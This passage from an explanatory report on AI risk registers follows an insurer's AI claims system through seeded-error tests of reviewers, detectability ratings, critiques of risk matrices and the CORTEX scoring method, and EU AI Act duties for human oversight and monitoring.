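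The repository has a companion list of safeguards, the AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, to which Popchanovska and colleagues added their four categories of response. The taxonomy has categories for monitoring after deployment and for incident response, so an insurer is more likely to spot gaps in these areas by looking for missing safeguards than by reading the list of risks. The taxonomy's examples of risk management include a hazard analysis method that applies Leveson's control model before an accident happens.

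The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard cover all four operational failures more directly.

| Failure | MIT AI Risk Repository | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed oversight | "Overreliance and unsafe use" | Define, assess and document human oversight | Guidance on reviewers who can override the system |
| Monitoring blind spot | No subdomain of its own | Monitor the system in live use | Monitor the system in operation |
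| Response gap | No subdomain of its own | Plan for incident response and recovery | Correct failures and deal with their causes |
| Untrained users | No subdomain of its own | Train staff and partners | Ensure that staff are competent |

Neither standard sets a number for any of these. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, criticise the NIST framework for having no method for combining risks into a score, and ISO/IEC 42001 for having neither a list of technical failures nor a way to score them. They acknowledge that these omissions are deliberate, so that organisations can choose methods that suit their business. But this also means an organisation can document its oversight process thoroughly without finding out how many errors its reviewers catch.

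### The insurer's entry, written twice

The insurer could record the risk of lapsed oversight in either of these ways.

| Field | Weak entry | Measurable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Oversight failure | Reviewers approve wrong refusals, which then reach policyholders |
| Owner | Blank | Head of claims review, with a named deputy |
| Safeguard | Human review | A reviewer reads every refusal before the letter goes out |
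| Measure | Blank | Catch rate on 50 seeded wrong refusals, planted during one week in every four |
| Limit | Blank | Fewer than 25 of the 50 caught |
| Time to detect | Blank | About five weeks for a large drop in the catch rate |
| Action at the limit | Blank | The owner doubles the reading time for refusals to six minutes until reviewers pass a repeat test |

No event at the insurer could prove the weak entry wrong, so it is about as informative as the general risk language in company filings. The measurable entry includes a test, and if the test fails, the owner knows what to do without calling a meeting. Reading the seeded refusals takes two and a half staff hours every four weeks. Doubling the reading time for the insurer's 1,200 weekly refusals adds 60 hours a week, so the insurer should agree to the extra hours before the limit is crossed.

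The limit has to allow for chance. If reviewers normally catch 60% of errors, they will catch fewer than 25 of 50 in about 6% of tests, even though nothing has changed. They would miss a limit of 30, which matches their usual rate, in more than 40% of tests. With the limit at 25, the next test has about a 90% chance of detecting a drop in the true rate to 40%. If that test misses the drop, the insurer will probably find it four weeks later.

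A measured target also gives the owner a reason to make the test easy. A head of claims review who chooses the seeded errors could pick payments on expired policies, which almost anyone would catch, and leave out misread exclusions. Someone outside the team should choose the seeded errors, preferably by copying past errors that reached policyholders.

The other three failures need separate entries because they have different owners and measures. For monitoring, the insurer could put an outdated policy document into a test copy of the system and record whether any alert follows. For response, it could run a drill and record how many hours staff take to pause a category of claims. For training, it could compare the catch rate of new reviewers with that of experienced ones. A single entry called "AI operational risk" would have to combine these measures, and an improvement in one could hide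 a decline in another.

### What detectability adds

Two risks with the same likelihood and impact can do very different amounts of damage if one goes unnoticed for much longer. Suppose the insurer's claims system could either stop working or silently refuse valid claims. On scales from 1 to 10, the insurer gives each failure a severity of 7 and an occurrence of 4, so both score 28.

Failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to find weak points in a product or process, adds a rating for how hard a failure is to detect. A rating of 1 means somebody will almost certainly notice the failure, and 10 means almost nobody will. The outage gets a 2, because staff would start calling within minutes, and the silent refusals get a 9.

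| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Severity × occurrence | Detection difficulty | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System outage | 7 | 4 | 28 | 2 | 56 |
| Silent wrong refusals | 7 | 4 | 28 | 9 | 252 |

The extra rating ranks the silent failure well ahead, which is probably right for the insurer. The rating stands in for time to detect, the part of the harm formula that an ordinary score leaves out. An insurer that knows its time to detect should record that instead. "Eight weeks" is more useful than a rating of 9 because a manager can multiply it by 50 wrong refusals a week and see that 400 policyholders are at risk.

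The detection rating is also the easiest of the three to get wrong, because managers tend to assume that a monitor works if it exists. If the insurer adds an alert for wrong refusals and lowers the rating from 9 to 3, the product falls from 252 to 84, even if nobody has checked whether the alert can go off. Anyone who had relied on the 67 empty checks in Wu's agent would have rated its failures as easy to detect. It is safer to leave the rating at 9 until the alert has caught an error planted to test it.

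### The case against risk scores

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and each cell has a score or colour. The best-known criticism of these scores is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which showed mathematically that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

This is easy to reproduce. Suppose the insurer divides likelihood into five bands of 20 percentage points and losses into five bands of $200,000.

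| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Bands | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | $390,000 | $152,100 | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| B | 41% | $210,000 | $86,100 | 3 × 2 | 6 |

Risk B gets the higher score, but its expected loss is little more than half of Risk A's, because both of A's values are near the top of their bands and both of B's are near the bottom. Even within one cell, risks that score 2 × 2 can have expected losses from $40,000 to $160,000.

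Cox found that risk matrices do especially badly when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Ranking the risks at random can then lead to better decisions than using a matrix. The risks of running an AI system may often follow this pattern. For example, an agent will produce a badly formatted report far more often than it deletes a database.

A related objection is that the ratings are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The silent refusals therefore aren't 4.5 times as serious as the outage just because 252 is 4.5 times 56. They still rank above the outage, because the two failures have the same severity and occurrence ratings and the refusals are harder to detect. Other rankings can reverse when one rating changes by a point. A third failure rated 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence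 and 5 for detection difficulty scores 225, below the silent refusals. If a colleague rated the refusals 8 instead of 9 for detection difficulty, they would score 224 and rank below the third failure. In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the product with a table that sets a priority for each combination of ratings.

Scores matter because managers use them to decide which risk owners get staff and money. If silent refusals rank 40th out of 60 risks, their owner may never get the two and a half hours needed for a test. Defenders of registers can argue that the main benefit comes from making someone take responsibility for each risk and discuss it regularly, rather than from the scores. This argument supports the insurer's measurable entry, which would work just as well without a score, but not the weak entry, which has no owner.

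### CORTEX and the risks nobody reports

CORTEX is an attempt to replace guesswork with data and a better formula. Muhammad and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to sort AI failures into 29 groups, and rated the likelihood (L) of each group according to how many incidents it had. They rated impact (I) from 1 to 5, largely by expert judgement, and combined the two ratings in a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

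U has a weight of 0.35 in the final score. Five ratings of the system and its setting share the other 0.65, such as how sensitive the use is, how much regulation applies and how much risk remains after safeguards. For a public chatbot or writing tool, these five ratings add 0.4375 to every group's score. The table shows the results for the groups closest to operational failures, with the top-scoring group for comparison.

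| Group | Incidents | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 57 | 5 | 5 | 0.770 |
| Overreliance on made-up output | 18 | 3 | 4 | 0.705 |
| Deployment drift | 13 | 2 | 3 | 0.617 |
| Lack of monitoring or audit trails | 12 | 1 | 3 | 0.543 |
| Failure to escalate to a person | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.543 |
| Overtrust caused by the interface | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.438 |

The bottom three scores are among the six lowest of all 29 groups, and no group covers untrained users. The low scores for monitoring and escalation come mostly from the likelihood ratings, which are based on publicly reported incidents. Companies with poor monitoring notice fewer failures and so report fewer, which makes a lack of monitoring look safer in CORTEX. If the insurer had its own evidence that monitoring gaps were common and harmful, and rated both likelihood and impact 4, the score would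 rise from 0.543 to 0.736, moving the risk from CORTEX's "moderate" tier to "high".

The incident counts are also doubtful. Muhammad and colleagues write that they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the 29 groups, but the counts they list add up to only 624. The scores also depend on how they sorted the incidents. The group for trusting invented output scores 0.705 and the group for trusting a misleading interface scores 0.438, although an incident in which a user believes a confident but false answer on a screen might fit both.

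The more elaborate formula does little to correct any of this. Within one system, the five extra ratings are the same for every group and U always rises with L × I, so CORTEX ranks the groups in the same order as plain multiplication. The curve also makes the most serious combinations stand out less, contrary to what Muhammad and colleagues say. Raising L × I from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. Because the curve has a weight of 0.35, no risk in a public chatbot can score below 0.4375 or above 0.7875, so the tiers for "minimal" risks (below 0.30) and "critical" ones (0.85 and above) would always be empty.

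Better safeguards hardly affect a CORTEX score. CORTEX has no separate rating for detectability, and it reduces the quality of all safeguards to a single number, R, which normally ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. If an insurer moved from the worst of these values to the best by naming owners, testing its monitors and rehearsing its response, its score would fall by only 0.045. The paper also reports that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for lack of monitoring by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the published formula this change would lower the score by 0.0075.

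Muhammad and colleagues also ran simulations that varied the ratings at random to show how uncertain the scores are. The risk "lack of monitoring" had a median score of 0.543, and 90% of its results were below 0.555. This narrow range is misleading because the simulation varied likelihood by only 10% in either direction, so it could not account for the possibility that most monitoring failures are never recorded in a database.

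The paper acknowledges that incidents are under-reported in databases, that its impact ratings rely heavily on expert judgement, and that a single number is a narrow measure of safeguards. It also calls missing logs a "visibility void" that deserves priority despite the modest score. That judgement seems right, but a manager who sorted the 29 groups by score would find missing logs near the bottom. The insurer would do better to estimate likelihood from its own near misses and seeded errors than from public incident counts.

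### What the EU AI Act requires

Four articles of the EU AI Act cover largely the same topics as a good risk register, but only for high-risk systems. None of them requires a register or a score.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Run a documented risk management system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Same dates |
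| 26 | Deployer | Assign capable overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | Same dates |
| 72 | Provider | Monitor the system after sale under a written plan | 2 August 2026, at least formally |

The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 9 requires providers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to use what they learn from monitoring after sale. However, paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 9* limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. A provider could warn its customers that reviewers may become careless, but it would not have to record that one customer gives its reviewers three minutes per claim. Providers must also test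 their systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance, but no such rule requires testing the people who check the output.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a system to enable its overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak requirement, since trained doctors still followed false advice from ChatGPT. Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must check in a day.

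Article 26 comes closest to the insurer's measurable entry. Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Support could arguably include enough time to read a file. But paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so a company might argue that it can set its own quotas. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists further duties, including keeping logs for at least six months and informing providers and authorities of risks and incidents. Six months of logs would have covered all eight weeks in which the insurer wrongly refused claims for garages and sheds.

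Many companies seem likely to meet Article 26 with something close to the weak entry. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams asked to prove human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who is supposed to oversee a system, but not whether they have the time or authority to do it. The article also warns that few teams have an approved note on why a system is or is not high-risk. The insurer's register should record who decided that its claims system is not high-risk, and why. Otherwise nobody may think to revisit the decision if the company starts using the system to price health insurance.

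Many systems will be exempt from these duties even after the dates in the table. Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that sells a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the unchanged design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. A company that bought a hiring tool in November 2027 might therefore never have to apply Article 26 to it, though it could still keep a register voluntarily.

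The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in the same uncertain position as the duty to report serious incidents. It falls under the Act's general start date of August 2026, which the amendments left unchanged (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty as already applicable to AI in several kinds of regulated product, but an authority could hardly enforce it for those products before August 2028.

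The monitoring plan is the part of the Act that could most easily include a limit, a time to detect and an action. The Act originally let the European Commission impose a standard template for the plan. The amendments removed that power to give providers more flexibility, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. If the template had a field for how long a failure could continue before the provider noticed it, many providers would probably fill it in.

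### Testing whether a register works

The number of recorded incidents is a poor measure of whether a register works. If the insurer records six incidents in the year before it starts a register and 15 in the year after, owners may be finding more failures because they now look for them. A drop could be equally misleading if owners stop reporting incidents that would reflect badly on their entries.

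A large insurer could run a fairer test. With 20 claims offices, it could introduce measurable entries in ten chosen at random and keep the old register in the other ten for six months. During that time, it would plant the same fault, such as an outdated policy document, in a test copy of each office's system and record how long staff took to notice and correct it. Detection time does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, so it avoids the main weakness of incident counts. A test with 20 offices would reveal only a large improvement, but a small one might not justify the extra work.

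Outsiders can rarely judge a company's risk register because it is usually confidential. Some public bodies publish part of this information. Since 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki have run public registers of the AI systems they use, with entries that describe human oversight and risks. These lists cover less than a full risk register, and their descriptions of oversight can be as vague as "human review". A city could make an entry much more useful by adding the date of the last test and the share of seeded errors that staff caught. It would have to keep the errors themselves secret so that staff didn't know what to look for.
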